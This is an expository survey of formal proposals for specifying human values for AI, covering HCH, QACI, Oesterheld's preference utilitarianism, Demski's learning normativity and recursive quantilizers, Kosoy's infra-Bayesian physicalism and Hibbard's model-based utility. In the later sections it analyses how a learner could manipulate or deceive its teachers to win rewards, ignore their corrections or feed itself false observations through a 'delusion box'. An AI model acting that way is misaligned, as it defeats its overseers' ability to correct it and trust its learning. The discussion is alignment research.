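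Other parts have no such guarantee. The rules in steps 2 and 3 must be programs that halt on every input, and no program can recognise exactly those that do. The answer in step 5 can be any expression in a formal language, so it might refer to Chaitin's constant. But there are only finitely many actions, so some short program prints the best one, just as some short program printed the villagers' final yes or no. The difficulty, as with Christiano's number, is guessing well.

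One interval may be too short for moral philosophy, but whoever writes the answer could say, in effect, "ask me again with these notes, and use what I say then". Suppose each question has one definite answer, which supplies the next question, and nothing else is carried over. The question file has a fixed length, so only finitely many different questions are possible, and the chain must eventually repeat itself, like the mind with a fixed memory in the previous section.

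Christiano's HCH, short for "humans consulting HCH", also builds a long deliberation out of short ones. A person answers a question and may consult copies of herself, each of whom may consult further copies. Limiting the depth makes this a finite tree. If each person consults three copies, down to four levels below the first person, the tree contains 1 + 3 + 9 + 27 + 81 = 121 people. A program that can simulate one person can then simulate the whole tree.

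Without a limit on the depth of the tree, the definition may not pick out any answer. If the person always passes the question on, nobody ever answers it. Or suppose that she always gives the opposite of her copy's answer, and that a copy with nobody to consult says "no". She then says "yes" with one level of copies below her, "no" with two and "yes" with three, and her answer keeps alternating as levels are added.

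### Preferences in a grid of cells

Yudkowsky, Christiano and Leake all rely on what people would say later, whereas Oesterheld (2018), in *Formalizing Preference Utilitarianism in Physical World Models*, tries to find preferences in physical objects as they are now. Preference utilitarianism holds that we should maximise the total satisfaction of everyone's preferences. Economists usually take the list of individuals and their utility functions as given. But a physical world contains only matter, so a complete definition must specify which objects have preferences and what they are.

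Oesterheld's world is a cellular automaton, a set of cells that change state by a fixed rule, as in the Game of Life. A structure is any pattern on finitely many cells. The degree to which a structure s at time i has the utility function u is a probability, which Bayes' theorem gives as

P(u | s@i) = P(s@i | u) · P(u) / P(s@i).

The notation s@i means that s exists at time i. P(s@i | u) is the probability that a roughly rational chooser who wanted to maximise the utility function u would have put s there. P(u) is the prior plausibility of u. Oesterheld suggests using Solomonoff's prior for it, so that simpler goals count for more. If each structure has exactly one utility function, P(s@i) is the sum of P(s@i | u) · P(u) over all utility functions u.

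For example, suppose only three goals are possible for a pattern that keeps repairing the block of cells next to it. The numbers below are invented.

| Goal u | P(u) | P(s@i given u) | Product | P(u given s@i) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the block intact | 0.3 | 0.40 | 0.120 | 0.94 |
| Increase disorder | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.002 | 0.02 |
| None (every history is equally good) | 0.5 | 0.01 | 0.005 | 0.04 |

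Disorder may well increase around this pattern, as it does around almost any other, so somebody who wanted disorder had little reason to choose this one. That is why the figure in the third column is low. A stone-like pattern that does nothing would get most of its probability from the last row, so its "preferences" would hardly affect any decision.

A structure's welfare in a history h is the average of u(h) over all utility functions, weighted by these probabilities. If the block stays intact, and that history is worth 1 to the first goal and 0 to the others, the welfare of the pattern is 0.94. The moral value of the history is the sum over all times, all structures and all utility functions:

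Σᵢ Σₛ Σᵤ P(u | s@i) · u(h).

The sum may diverge, since a history can contain infinitely many structures. Oesterheld proposes subtracting one history's series from the other's term by term and checking whether the total is positive. If one history gives a welfare of 2 at every step and another gives 1, both totals are infinite, but the differences are 1 + 1 + 1 + …, so the first history is better. This doesn't always work, because the order of the terms can affect the result. The sum also gives 2u twice the weight of u, although both represent the same preferences. Oesterheld sets that problem aside, but mentions that limiting utilities to the range from 0 to 1 would allow some normalisation.

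He states that the formalisation is "incomputable in theory and practice". It contains infinite sums as well as Solomonoff's prior, which no program can compute. This prior gives zero probability to every uncomputable utility function, so the theory can attribute only computable preferences to an individual, even though the total is uncomputable. As with AIXI, the uncomputability comes from the inference and not from anyone's preferences. The theory also doesn't help Demski, because his preference about the button is uncomputable and the theory would therefore never attribute it to anyone.

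An agent could try to estimate the sum by considering only short programs and nearby structures. But as with predictions from Solomonoff's prior, the estimate may rise or fall by an unknown amount as the agent finds more programs. Oesterheld thinks the sum's uncomputability also makes the theory harder to evaluate. Trivial objects with trivial preferences might dominate the total, which is hard to check because nobody can calculate the total.

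### Many idealisations

Oesterheld's definition depends on the programming language behind the prior, but not on how a deliberation goes. The other definitions depend on many details of the deliberation. In Yudkowsky's essay, Fred has never heard of AI and would need years of education before he could specify one. Yudkowsky accepts that if chance events took that education in different directions, the resulting Freds would probably write different AIs.

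Christiano's critics identified several ways the set-up could influence the result. The person has to create her own surroundings from scratch, and an early choice may affect every later one. She might procrastinate indefinitely with an attractive simulated partner. If she is selfish, she might tell the AI to value the simulated people over the living ones. Christiano himself noted that someone who finds she has an infinitely powerful computer will realise her situation is hypothetical, which may change her views about the moral importance of hypothetical people.

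The general approach, which philosophers call idealising subjectivism, holds that something is valuable for a person if a suitably improved version of her would value it. But a person can be improved in many ways. A surgeon, for example, might wonder how much of her income to give to strangers. If she knew every stranger's life as vividly as her own, she might give almost all of it. After fifty years of quiet reflection, she might settle on a tenth. If someone greatly increased her intelligence, she might come to care about something she can't now understand. Each version of her is better informed or more thoughtful than she is, but the idea of improvement doesn't determine which one she should obey.

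The surgeon could choose the version of herself that she would most like to resemble, but she would be choosing by her present values, which she wanted to improve. Or she could ask an improved self which improvement is best, but she would have to pick that self first. Yudkowsky's plan is to begin with a decent definition and use it to find out which definition people would prefer. He acknowledges that different starting definitions may lead to different stable results, or all to the same one. For example, if the surgeon reflected alone, she might conclude that people should reflect alone, and if she reflected in company, that they should reflect in company. In either case she would endorse the procedure she had already used, so using it to look for a better one would change nothing.

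Critics also object that the approach makes people passive by treating their values as already there to be found. Yudkowsky partly agrees. He thinks it unlikely that there is one grand moral theory for everyone to discover, and expects that people will have to settle some questions "by making the decision". Where humanity's future depends on such a decision, he wants the AI to keep the options open and wait.

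A more modest use of idealisation avoids some of these problems. The surgeon can treat her imagined selves as advisers and give some more weight than others. But she then has to choose the weights, much as the villager had to decide how much the economic and hippie outlooks should count.

### Four ways a deliberation can go

A deliberation may stop, converge with a known error, converge with an unknown error, or fail to settle on a single result.

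Deliberation can end without reaching the best result. The philosopher John Rawls used "reflective equilibrium" for the state a person reaches after adjusting her principles and her judgements about particular cases until they fit together. Suppose someone is considering two principles about lying and two judgements about whether to lie to a murderer who asks where his victim is hiding. The table gives an invented score for how well each combination fits together.

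| | Lying to the murderer is wrong | Lying to the murderer is right |
|---|---|---|
| Never lie | 6 | 4 |
| Lie only to prevent serious harm | 5 | 9 |

She adjusts the principle and the judgement in turn, and makes a change only if it raises the score. There are four combinations, so she stops after at most three changes. If she starts from "never lie" and "wrong", changing the principle alone lowers the score to 5 and changing the judgement alone lowers it to 4. She is therefore in equilibrium at 6, although another combination scores 9. If she starts with the judgement that the lie is right, she ends at 9. A program can compute the result from either starting point, but her stopping is weak evidence that she has found the best view.

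Estimates of an agent's values can sometimes converge with a known error. Suppose we define the merit of a policy as the probability that a person would approve of it after a simulated year of thought, where chance events during the year can affect her verdict. Every simulation ends after that year. With 10,000 independent runs, the share of approvals will be within about one percentage point of the true probability 95 per cent of the time, and quadrupling the number of runs halves this margin. An agent can decide beforehand how much accuracy a choice requires.

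Someone who tests a moral principle against an endless list of imaginary cases can be wrong without knowing it. She accepts the principle until she meets a case that refutes it, and then rejects it for good. As in the trial-and-error method for the halting problem, she changes her verdict at most once but may never know that her verdict is final.

The last outcome includes both endless cycles and results that depend on the starting point. Yudkowsky's banana example leads to a cycle if the AI acts on the person's latest wish. The AI brings the banana, she no longer wants it, the AI takes it away, and she wants it again. The two surgeons are an example of results that depend on the starting point, since each endorses their own way of reflecting.

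| Outcome | Coherent extrapolated volition | Christiano's definition | QACI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stops | The AI acts on the predicted result where people agree | The group outputs its number | The final answer supplies the scores |
| Converges, error known | The AI waits until the remaining spread is small | The group stops when the error is small enough | The answerer asks for enough further rounds |
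| Converges, error unknown | The AI estimates the spread, and leaves the matter open if it is too large | The group stops at an arbitrary point or gives no output | The scores depend on the number of rounds |
| Cycles or splits | The AI acts only where the results agree | The number depends on when the group stops and whose brain it started from | The scores depend on the number of rounds and on who answers |

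In the last two rows, Christiano's definition and QACI can still yield a definite utility if somebody eventually writes an answer, but we could no longer claim that unlimited deliberation would support that answer. The group at the terminal would have to decide when further thought is no longer worthwhile, which is a moral judgement like the ones it was supposed to settle. Under Yudkowsky's proposal we could still claim that unlimited deliberation would support the result, but the AI may have very little to do. Demski's kind of agent acts on revisable expectations and never needs the final value, so it copes well with an unknown error. If there is no final value, it is in no better position than the others, because its expectations have nothing to be right about.

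No general method can determine from a description of the deliberator which of these outcomes will occur, because she might change her verdict only if a certain program halts. An AI that had to know which outcome it faced before acting could therefore wait forever. Under Yudkowsky's rule for chaotic predictions, the AI only has to estimate how much the predictions disagree, and can then leave the question open or shut down.

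## A learner without a final loss function

Each definition in the previous section fixes the AI's task in advance, even if nobody can carry out the deliberation it describes. In *Learning Normativity* (2020), Demski asked how a machine could learn what people value when its teachers can't write down even a definition of that kind. In machine learning, programmers usually state the task as a loss function, a rule that assigns each possible output a number, with higher numbers for worse outputs. Training then changes the learner to lower that number. A loss function is in effect a utility function with the sign reversed, so a programmer who trusts one completely treats a specification of value as finished.

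Demski uses "normativity" to mean correct behaviour, roughly what people mean by "should". His main example is language. Children hear plenty of mistakes, adults sometimes misjudge a sentence, and linguists have never written down all the rules. Usage, judgements and rules all help a child learn, and nearly every child learns to speak correctly even though none of these is the final standard. People could even recognise a machine that wrote better than they do, because they judge sentences better than they produce them.

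### What the learner must be able to do

If programmers write down people's values directly, they will leave something out, and a machine that pursues the written version hard enough will exploit the gap. They can instead have the machine learn the values from people, but then they need a loss function to measure how well it has learned. If that function measures agreement with what people say, the machine can do well by manipulating them. They can also have the machine learn how to learn, but that requires another loss function. Demski thinks each step up helps because people can give useful guidance at each level, but it always leaves a new loss function to specify. He therefore wants a system that can learn at every level and never treats a loss function as perfect. Since nobody can teach infinitely many levels separately, what the system learns at one level must also inform the others.

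He also wants the system to treat no piece of feedback as beyond doubt. One method, from Richard Jeffrey, who also developed the theory of desirability, lets a teacher set the probability that an answer is wrong to, say, 90 per cent. Another, called virtual evidence, lets her state only how strong her evidence is. Suppose her complaint is nine times as likely if the answer is wrong as if it is right. It would then raise a machine's probability that the answer is wrong from 50 per cent to 90, or from 10 per cent to 50. In both methods, later evidence can outweigh her feedback.

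Demski doesn't think this is enough, because the machine must also be able to revise its interpretation of past feedback. It might learn that a teacher is careless just before lunch, or that by "weird" she sometimes means "unusual" and sometimes "bad".

Finally, teachers should be able to judge how the machine thinks as well as what it produces. Demski calls this process-level feedback. It must reach every part of the system that can adapt, including the part that handles feedback, and the system must generalise from it.

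### One correction at several levels

The following example is not Demski's. A woman asks a machine to draft a condolence letter to a colleague whose father has died. She replies that the draft is "too long", and the machine cuts the paragraph about her memory of the father because it is the longest. She corrects the machine by asking for the memory back and striking out the formal phrases around it.

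Then she corrects the rule the machine used to interpret her comment. She explains that when she calls a personal letter too long, she usually means it is padded. The machine can now reinterpret her earlier complaints.

The machine had learned its rule for reading corrections by checking which shortened drafts people accepted. She corrects that way of learning the rule too, because people who are tired or grieving accept drafts they don't like.

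She will probably run out of things to say after another level or two, but the point that acceptance isn't approval still applies at higher levels. If the machine chooses between learning methods by checking which one its users put up with, it again mistakes acceptance for approval. If the levels share what they learn, she has to make the point only once.

She might also object to the machine's reasoning even if she likes the letter. Suppose its working notes show that it kept the letter short because she was too upset to check it carefully. She should be able to condemn that way of thinking, and the machine should then avoid it everywhere, including when it decides what her comments mean.

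### Why ordinary learning theory falls short

A Bayesian learner can easily discard a hypothesis when told to, but it doesn't generalise from the order. Suppose it gives probability 0.2 to each of two manipulative hypotheses and 0.6 to an honest one. A teacher deletes one of the manipulative hypotheses. The learner then rescales the remaining probabilities to add up to 1, which raises the honest hypothesis to 0.75 but also raises the other manipulative one to 0.25. Demski points out that Solomonoff's prior has this defect even when the two manipulative hypotheses are programs with the same beginning.

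*Four Motivations for Learning Normativity* (2021) considers adding a second layer of hypotheses to predict which hypotheses in the first layer are harmful. The second layer would generalise from the teacher's examples, but its hypotheses could also be harmful, and nobody could give feedback on them. Demski would rather have hypotheses rate one another and themselves, though he says it is quite unclear how a learner should update such a system. An observation that supports one hypothesis also changes the credibility of every hypothesis which that one rates as good or bad, and this seems to violate Bayes' rule. A commenter guessed that a couple of people working part-time could solve this within a few years. Demski agreed that the problem might not delay anyone for long by itself, but said that part of the difficulty was solving it together with everything else on his list.

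In *Normativity* (2020), Demski describes wanting a level that also oversees itself, so that adding a supervisor creates no new level where problems can arise. If the levels are numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, a supervisor above all of them occupies position ω, and someone can always place another above it at ω + 1. He wants adding a supervisor to be more like adding one member to an infinite collection, which doesn't make the collection any larger (ℵ₀ + 1 = ℵ₀).

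### Recursive quantilizers

Demski's attempt at a mechanism starts from the quantilizer, a cautious alternative to a system that always picks the highest-scoring output. A quantilizer has a value function, which may be wrong, and a trusted distribution of outputs, in which disasters are rare. It ranks the outputs by the value function and draws one at random from the top fraction q of the distribution.

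Suppose the trusted distribution contains 1,000 equally likely plans, one of them disastrous, and the value function mistakenly ranks that plan first. A maximiser always picks it, while a quantilizer that draws at random from the top tenth picks it with probability 1/100. Restricting the draw to the top fraction q multiplies any plan's probability by at most 1/q. So if disastrous plans have total probability c in the trusted distribution, the quantilizer picks one with probability at most c/q, however bad the value function is.

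In the recursive version, quantilizers also choose the value function, the trusted distribution and the fraction. They select bundles, each of which contains all three together with an answer for the user. One step works as follows:

1. Draw three bundles independently.
2. Take the value function from the first, the trusted distribution from the second and the fraction from the third.
3. Quantilize with these three to produce a new bundle.

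After three rounds, a bundle depends on 3³ = 27 starting bundles. Demski looks for a stationary distribution of bundles, meaning one that another round would leave unchanged, and takes the user's answer from a bundle drawn from it. Many stationary distributions would be useless or harmful, so the teachers guide the result through the choice of starting distribution. If they reject an answer, a way of scoring answers, or a way of scoring those scores, the system lowers the probability of every starting distribution that tends to produce it.

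He found two serious faults in this design. Someone has to decide how each piece of feedback changes the probabilities, and that interpretation is then fixed forever. A harmful starting bundle might also select innocent-looking successors with subtle faults and then disappear, so feedback on the final bundles would no longer reach it.

*Recursive Quantilizers II* (2020) replaces the bundles with question-answering systems. People supply the first trusted distribution and a first loss function that takes all their feedback more or less literally. Quantilizing with these gives a distribution over systems. In the next round, two systems are drawn from that distribution. One supplies a value function and the other a trusted distribution, which are used to quantilize again. Later systems are supposed to interpret the feedback better, but literal feedback still shapes the first round, so people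 always influence the result.

The practical version replaces each round's result with a cheaper learned approximation. It resembles Christiano's iterated amplification, which trains a machine to approximate HCH, but people no longer make the decisions at every stage. Demski's own verdicts on the two designs are roughly these:

| Requirement | First design | Revised design |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertain feedback | Missing, but easy to add | Left to the first loss function |
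| Feedback open to reinterpretation | Fails | Met in the ideal version |
| No perfect loss function | Largely met | As before |
| Learning at every level, with sharing | Largely met | As before |
| Feedback on the whole process | Partly met, because harmful starting bundles can escape | Met in the ideal version |
| Generalising from that feedback | Largely met, except at the start | Met in the ideal version |

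Demski warns that, in the practical version, a partly trained system may become so confident that its teachers are wrong that it starts to ignore their feedback.

Repetition also weakens the guarantee that makes quantilizers attractive. Suppose disasters have probability 0.001 in the first trusted distribution, each round draws from the best tenth, and each new trusted distribution is only as safe as the round that produced it. The bound on the risk is 0.01 after one round, 0.1 after two and 1 after three, so by the third round it guarantees nothing. If each round instead added at most half as much risk as the one before, the total could never exceed twice the first round's risk. Demski suggests such a requirement, but earlier systems in the chain would have to estimate the risks, and one bad estimate could be catastrophic.

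The first trusted distribution is also a problem. For every system that fits the feedback and has the intended values, Demski expected many equally coherent systems with different values. Disasters would then be more common than the systems people want, so c would be larger than q and the bound c/q would be above 1 from the start. He also saw no guarantee against Dutch books, sets of bets that together lose for certain, because the standard of good reasoning in each round is rebuilt from the previous round's principles. He ended the post suspecting that quantilizers were the wrong starting point.

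The bound for a single quantilizer is the only proved guarantee here. Demski concedes that the first design may never reach a stationary distribution. He offered it to show that the requirements were not impossible, and he reports no working system.

### When the teaching can stop

Demski doesn't expect the teaching to produce a finished account of human values. In *Normativity*, he accepts that there are facts about what people do and which arguments they respond to, but denies that there is a ground truth about what they should value. There is only a process of revision, which can also revise its own standards. He treats "what people would conclude after long thought" as one more imperfect proxy. Teachers can offer it to the machine, point out that the imagined thinkers might go mad, and comment on how the machine handles that problem.

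Demski says that people will never pin down their values completely, but that this would stop being a concern once the machine reasoned enough like them, or as they would want to reason. Adam Shimi, another researcher, asked whether that meant stopping at some level after all. Demski replied that the teaching stops after a certain amount of learning, not at a certain level. People are unsure how to settle philosophical questions, and once the machine is unsure in nearly the same way, they no longer need to give it explicit feedback.

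Demski's learner could reach this stopping point even if the deliberation never settles. If the villagers' weight on atmosphere moves back and forth forever, a machine has no final weight to learn, but it can still hesitate over the same questions as the villagers and respond to the same arguments.

However, he admits that he can't define a close match exactly. To do so, we would have to define our own philosophical taste, and the problem arose because we have no such definition.

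Suppose the villager and a machine both think there is a 50 per cent chance that selling the village's spring is right. A neighbour suggests a fence with a gate, and the villager moves to 70 per cent while the machine drops to 20. Their uncertainty differed even though they gave the same probability at first, so to match hers, the machine must also respond to new arguments as she would. It shouldn't copy every response, though, because she might not want it to be swayed by the company's advertising even if she would be. It should copy only the changes of mind that she would endorse, and she has not finished working out which those are.

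The circularity rules out a definition, but a test is still possible. An examiner who has no complete theory of French can tell that a student speaks it well. Teachers could likewise leave some moral questions and arguments out of the machine's training, then check whether it hesitates and changes its mind where they do. But they can ask only finitely many questions, they will grade some answers wrongly, and a machine that merely predicts their grades could pass. Teachers also learn least from the test about questions that nobody has thought of yet, where a machine has the least guidance.

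A commenter called Bunthut doubted that such a learner could exist, because it would still need a formal system with fixed assumptions that it could not revise. Demski compared the learner to a programmable computer, whose fixed hardware hardly limits what people can run on it. Solomonoff's method can learn any computable pattern, but it can't learn to choose hypotheses by something other than Bayes' rule. Demski wants a system with fewer commitments than that, though still some.

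A learner whose fixed rules a computer can run is a program, so its expectations after any given feedback are computable, even if nobody ever finishes specifying the values it learns.

### Objections from readers

In 2021 Jérémy reviewed *Learning Normativity* for a group that also included Shimi and Joe Collman, as an experiment in peer review for forum posts. He objected that language has no single correct usage. Journalists and novelists treat facts differently, and readers of different genres accept different things, so a superhuman writer would do better than people at many separate tasks without coming closer to one ideal. The objection also applies to values, where pluralists deny that there is one ideal. A learner could avoid this problem by learning a different norm for each setting, but then less of what it learned in one setting would apply in another.

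The reviewers also complain that Demski never defines "feedback" or "process". They point out that merging all the levels into one learner works only if the higher levels contain a limited amount of useful information. If each level revealed more important lessons than the one below it, no finite amount of teaching would be enough. They add that different self-examining learners may not reach the same conclusions.

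Rohin Shah, who reviewed the proposal for the *Alignment Newsletter*, doubted that people can give good feedback at high levels, where they often miss things that would be obvious in a concrete case. Demski answered that his system only has to be able to use such feedback. He said it could extend what it learned at the lower levels, and that comments on good reasoning often apply to all levels.

Shah also thought the requirements were stronger than necessary, because a fixed but rough method of inferring people's preferences may be good enough. Researchers often assume, for example, that the better an action is by a person's own standards, the more likely that person is to choose it. Demski replied that a sufficiently capable machine relying on this assumption would go badly wrong wherever mistakes are more common than correct choices. If most people give the same wrong answer to a puzzle,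 the machine would conclude that they prefer the wrong answer. Shah was content with methods that people can repair as machines improve, while Demski worried that a machine might turn out more capable than its makers had estimated.

Shah's sharpest objection was a dilemma. If the order of the feedback matters, early mistakes can permanently distort how the machine interprets later feedback. If the order doesn't matter, the machine can't get better at interpreting feedback as it goes along. Demski's solution is to restart the training whenever new feedback arrives. In the first round, the machine interprets all the feedback so far in the simple way, and in each later round it interprets all of it again with more understanding. In principle this avoids the dilemma, because the machine's interpretation improves without depending on the order in which the feedback arrived. Demski admits that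 constant restarts would be impractical. Shah still suspected that the first round could lock in a bad interpretation, and the two didn't resolve this disagreement.

### Feedback as trade

Demski collected these posts in the series *Pointing at Normativity*. In two later entries, *Complete Feedback* (2024) and *Judgements: Merging Prediction & Evidence* (2025), he returns to the markets of logical induction.

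Feedback is complete, in his sense, if a teacher can add any trader she likes to the market. If she distrusts a trader already there, she can add one that makes the opposite trades. In reinforcement learning, by contrast, the teacher controls only the rewards. A machine trained this way may hypothesize that its goal is whatever makes the teacher give a reward. This hypothesis predicts every reward correctly, including those the machine would get by deceiving her, so no pattern of rewards counts against it. With complete feedback, she can oppose the hypothesis directly.

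The machine accepts all past feedback but need not trust feedback it expects to receive. Its teachers should train it to distrust any feedback it could get by manipulating them. Demski thinks complete feedback is in some sense necessary for safety, but not sufficient. A manipulative hypothesis that already has enough influence could still lead the teachers to strengthen it, unless they recognise it and give feedback against it.

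One reader found the idea confusing because logical induction concerns beliefs, while a machine's willingness to accept correction seemed to him to depend on what it wants. He warned that if training keeps pushing a system towards accurate beliefs while a teacher steers some of them elsewhere, the training may bypass the teacher's influence. Demski answered that the market can also represent desires, for example as shares in an unknown utility. He added that even a system trained only to predict may develop hypotheses that pursue goals, so its teachers need a way to oppose those too.

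The 2025 post starts with two ways to trade in such a market. Some participants try to profit by predicting prices, as a hypothesis predicts data. Others spend money to keep prices accurate, by buying shares in X when they observe X. Demski argues that the two differ in degree, and calls both "judgement". In the letter example, the woman's complaint would be a purchase that moves a price, and her remark about tired people would be a bet against such purchases. If her funds are limited, other traders can eventually outbid her, so her feedback counts but is not final.

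The theorems about logical inductors don't show that such a market would learn well, because they assume a deductive process that never retracts anything, whereas a teacher can. In 2024 Demski expected a modified logical induction criterion to give guarantees for systems with complete feedback, but he listed this as an open question. He also left open whether designers can keep a machine from manipulating its teachers without giving it a reason to ignore any future correction it considers corrupt.

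## Computable utility in the agent's own vocabulary

A learner like Demski's never needs a finished utility function, but Kosoy thinks an agent can have a finished, computable one without knowing in advance what the world is made of. In the discussion under *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions*, she agreed with Demski that utility shouldn't be a function of microscopic physics, and she would define it in whatever terms the agent cares about. Physics would come later, as a finer model of how the things described in those terms behave.

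Her example of a clear preference is an agent that wants as many diamonds as possible. Suppose it owns a vault with room for 100 stones, and its utility is the number of diamonds in the vault a year from now. At first it knows diamonds only as hard, clear stones. Later it learns that a diamond is a lattice of carbon atoms and that hot carbon combines with oxygen. It now predicts that a fire would burn the diamonds, so it buys a fireproof door. Its forecasts have changed, but its utility is still the number of diamonds in the vault, which a program can still count.

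If s is a detailed physical state and t(s) describes the same state in terms of stones, the expected utility of an act a is

Σₛ P(s | a) · U(t(s)).

Learning physics changes the probabilities P and the translation t, but not the utility function U. On the reductive view, U itself had to pick out the diamonds from a description in terms of quarks. Here the agent learns to do that as it learns the physics.

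### Uncertainty about the fine detail

Before it learns about atoms, the agent has no sensible probabilities for their arrangements. Kosoy represents this with infra-Bayesianism, which she developed with Alexander Appel. In the AXRP interview *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (2022), she explains that the theory is meant for analysing learning agents when we can't assume that the real environment is among their hypotheses. An agent's belief is a set of probability distributions instead of a single one, and the agent rates each act by its worst expected utility over the set.

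Demski worried that this would make an agent far too cautious. He suggested that people who reasoned this way with everyday physics would fear that any experiment under unusual conditions might destroy the world. Suppose a machine takes one diamond and either returns two or destroys it. If the agent thinks the chance of destruction could be anything from 0 to 1, the worst expected result is no diamonds, so it refuses to use the machine.

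Kosoy replied that the agent isn't completely ignorant about the fine detail. Its prior consists of many refinements of the coarse belief, and most of them considerably narrow down what will happen. Suppose the agent gives weight 0.9 to an atomic theory on which the chance of destruction is at most 2 per cent, and 0.1 to a hypothesis that puts no limit on that chance. The worst expected result is then 0.9 × 0.98 × 2 + 0.1 × 0 = 1.764 diamonds, which is better than keeping one. Demski accepted this answer.

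Kosoy added that every refinement could assign exact probabilities. But the agent would then have exact probabilities for a world that includes its own actions, which she thinks is inconsistent with its freedom to choose those actions.

The diamond agent has only one vocabulary, so it doesn't test Demski's other objection, that people like the villager switch between several. Kosoy replied to that objection by modeling human preferences as changing over time.

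### From diamonds to computations

An agent has an ontological crisis if its best theory of the world no longer uses the terms in which it defined its values. Kosoy and Appel, in *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism*, think that using the translation t to address the crisis creates other problems. Once a hypothesis contains a translation from atoms to diamonds, adding a strange law about diamonds, such as "if all diamonds are in one vault, gravity doubles", takes only a few more bits. A prior that favours short hypotheses would then give such laws too much probability. Without the translation, the law would have to describe diamonds in terms of atoms, which would make it much longer.

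Kosoy and Appel therefore attach value to computations. In their theory, the value of a physical process depends on which programs it runs. A hypothesis describes how the outputs of programs might relate to the state of the physical world, and it can describe that state in its own terms. A mathematical operation called the bridge transform then identifies which facts about programs the physical world reveals.

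In a simple case with one program, the agent doesn't know whether the program prints 0 or 1. The agent believes a lamp will be green with probability 0.9 if the program prints 1 and with probability 0.3 if it prints 0. Otherwise the lamp will be red. The two distributions overlap by 0.3 for green and 0.1 for red, so with probability up to 0.4 the lamp's colour may have nothing to do with the program. With the remaining probability 0.6, the output must determine the colour. The agent concludes that the universe runs the program with probability at least 0.6.

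This calculation only makes sense if the agent is unsure of the output and has no fixed probabilities for it. Kosoy says the answer to whether the universe is running 2 + 2 is always yes. That is why she thinks the theory needs sets of distributions.

To define a diamond maximiser, we first choose a theory of physics that can describe diamonds. It could be everyday physics, which describes them by hardness and transparency, or quantum mechanics, which describes them by molecular structure. A possible history of diamonds counts as real if the universe runs the computation that simulates it. Kosoy and Appel give the details for a world like the Game of Life and expect the same method to work for diamonds. They don't yet know how to treat a physical theory that involves chance. They think human preferences aren't very different, because people define most of what they value in terms of some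 implicit "theory of people".

This gives Kosoy a good answer to Demski's claim that there is no final list of entities to which utility could apply. People may keep inventing concepts, but any program that describes one was already on the list of all programs. However, fixing the domain doesn't determine which function on it to choose. Kosoy and Appel themselves say that there is no single right definition of "diamond". The two definitions above might agree in our universe but disagree in another, where stones that look and behave like diamonds are made of something else. Someone who wants diamonds may never have considered which definition she means.

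The shift to computations also seems to change what the agent wants. If a computer simulates diamonds accurately enough, the universe runs the relevant computation, so the agent counts the simulated diamonds as real. A jeweller would disagree, and a mother who wants her children to be well would not accept a simulation of them instead.

The theory supports Kosoy's position on ontology more than her position on computability. Kosoy and Appel work with finitely many programs, outputs and time steps. Their loss function, which gives higher numbers to worse results, is therefore a finite table, and a program can compute it if the entries are computable numbers. Difficult cases, such as a button that someone may press on any of infinitely many days, arise only when the theory covers infinite sets. In her review of Demski's post, Kosoy claims only that her theory solves the ontology problem without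 giving up utility functions, although it replaces ordinary expected values with worst-case expected values.

### Why more computation was always better

Kosoy dislikes what follows from the monotonicity principle in the first version of the theory. Under this principle, an agent's loss can never increase when the universe runs more computations, so the destruction of everything is always the worst outcome. Adding a separate world can also never make things worse, however much its inhabitants suffer. For an agent that cares only about its own experiences, death is the worst outcome.

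The principle follows from the agent's worst-case reasoning. In the lamp example, the agent could establish that the universe probably runs a program, but it could never rule this out, because a closer look at the world might always reveal more computations. If the agent dislikes some computation, it must therefore always allow that the universe may be running it unseen.

Kosoy illustrates the principle with an agent that can have only two experiences, seeing a red room and seeing a green room. Suppose it hates the red room and likes the green one. The losses in the second column below are invented. Each entry in the third column is the highest loss among that row and every row that adds experiences to it.

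| Experiences the universe runs | Loss the agent started with | Loss it ends up using |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 5 |
| Red only | 5 | 5 |
| Green only | −3 | 2 |
| Both | 2 | 2 |

The agent would have preferred no experience at all to the red room, but it ends up treating the two as equally bad.

People can easily imagine worlds that are worse than nothing. Looking back after a year, Kosoy called the theory's conflict with such preferences the strongest objection to it, and said that every solution she knew required accepting something philosophically strange. Kosoy and Appel thought it most plausible that perfect physicalists must obey the principle and that humans aren't perfect physicalists, but they also considered that the theory might be wrong. They expected an AI that followed the principle to serve its users well in most situations but to choose wrongly between destruction and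 a future worse than destruction. They warned that they might have overlooked other failures.

*Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (2025) revises the definitions to remove the principle, which it describes as the biggest limitation of the earlier version. In one form of the revised theory, hypotheses specify directly which programs run, subject to two conditions. If the output of one program determines whether another runs, the first must run too, and if two programs are logically equivalent, the universe runs both or neither. An agent can then prefer an empty world to a terrible one. The revised theory still holds that something exists if the universe runs the right computation "in any way", and it still has the problem of simulated diamonds.

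### When the learned model has no diamonds

Hibbard (2012), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, keeps utility computable by calculating it from a finite model of the environment, which the agent learns from its actions and observations. Because the designers don't know the model in advance, they provide a specification, such as a description or a set of pictures, and an algorithm searches the learned model for something that matches it.

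Hibbard wanted to stop agents from deceiving themselves. An agent that values only its observations would use a "delusion box", a device that lets it choose what it observes. Hibbard's counterexample is his own concern for his dogs. He can't see or hear them, but he believes they are resting in the kitchen. He cares about the dogs in his mental model rather than the sight of them.

Hibbard demonstrates the idea with a small artificial world with three on-off variables. The agent sees two of them and scores 1 whenever it correctly guesses the third, which copies the first with a delay of one step. The first variable follows a fixed rule 99 per cent of the time and does the opposite otherwise. If the agent used the delusion box to feed itself false observations, it would have to rely on the rule alone, and the chance that the rule had held for 100 steps would be only 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 per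 cent. The agent therefore does not use the box. Hibbard notes that this incentive to keep observing disappears in a fully predictable world once the agent has learned how it works.

He proves that a program can compute the utility of any finite history under three conditions. The model must be of a standard finite kind, a program must be able to find it from the history, and the algorithm that looks for a match must always halt. No known method finds the best model overall, so the agent may have to use an approximation, for instance by considering only programs up to a fixed length.

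Making utility computable in this way limits what the agent can want. Hibbard's agent gives each step a utility between 0 and 1 and adds these up using weights that have a finite sum. Steps in the distant future therefore hardly matter, so the agent can't want a button to be pressed eventually, no matter how late.

The matching algorithm may also find several candidates or none. A diamond maximiser that learns chemistry might have to decide whether a thin film of diamond on a drill bit counts. Modern chemistry has no phlogiston, the substance chemists once thought burning things released, so for an agent that values it, the algorithm would halt and return no match. Hibbard says an agent in this position may fail or may keep learning in the hope of finding a match. He expects designers to know enough about the physical world to write specifications that avoid the problem.

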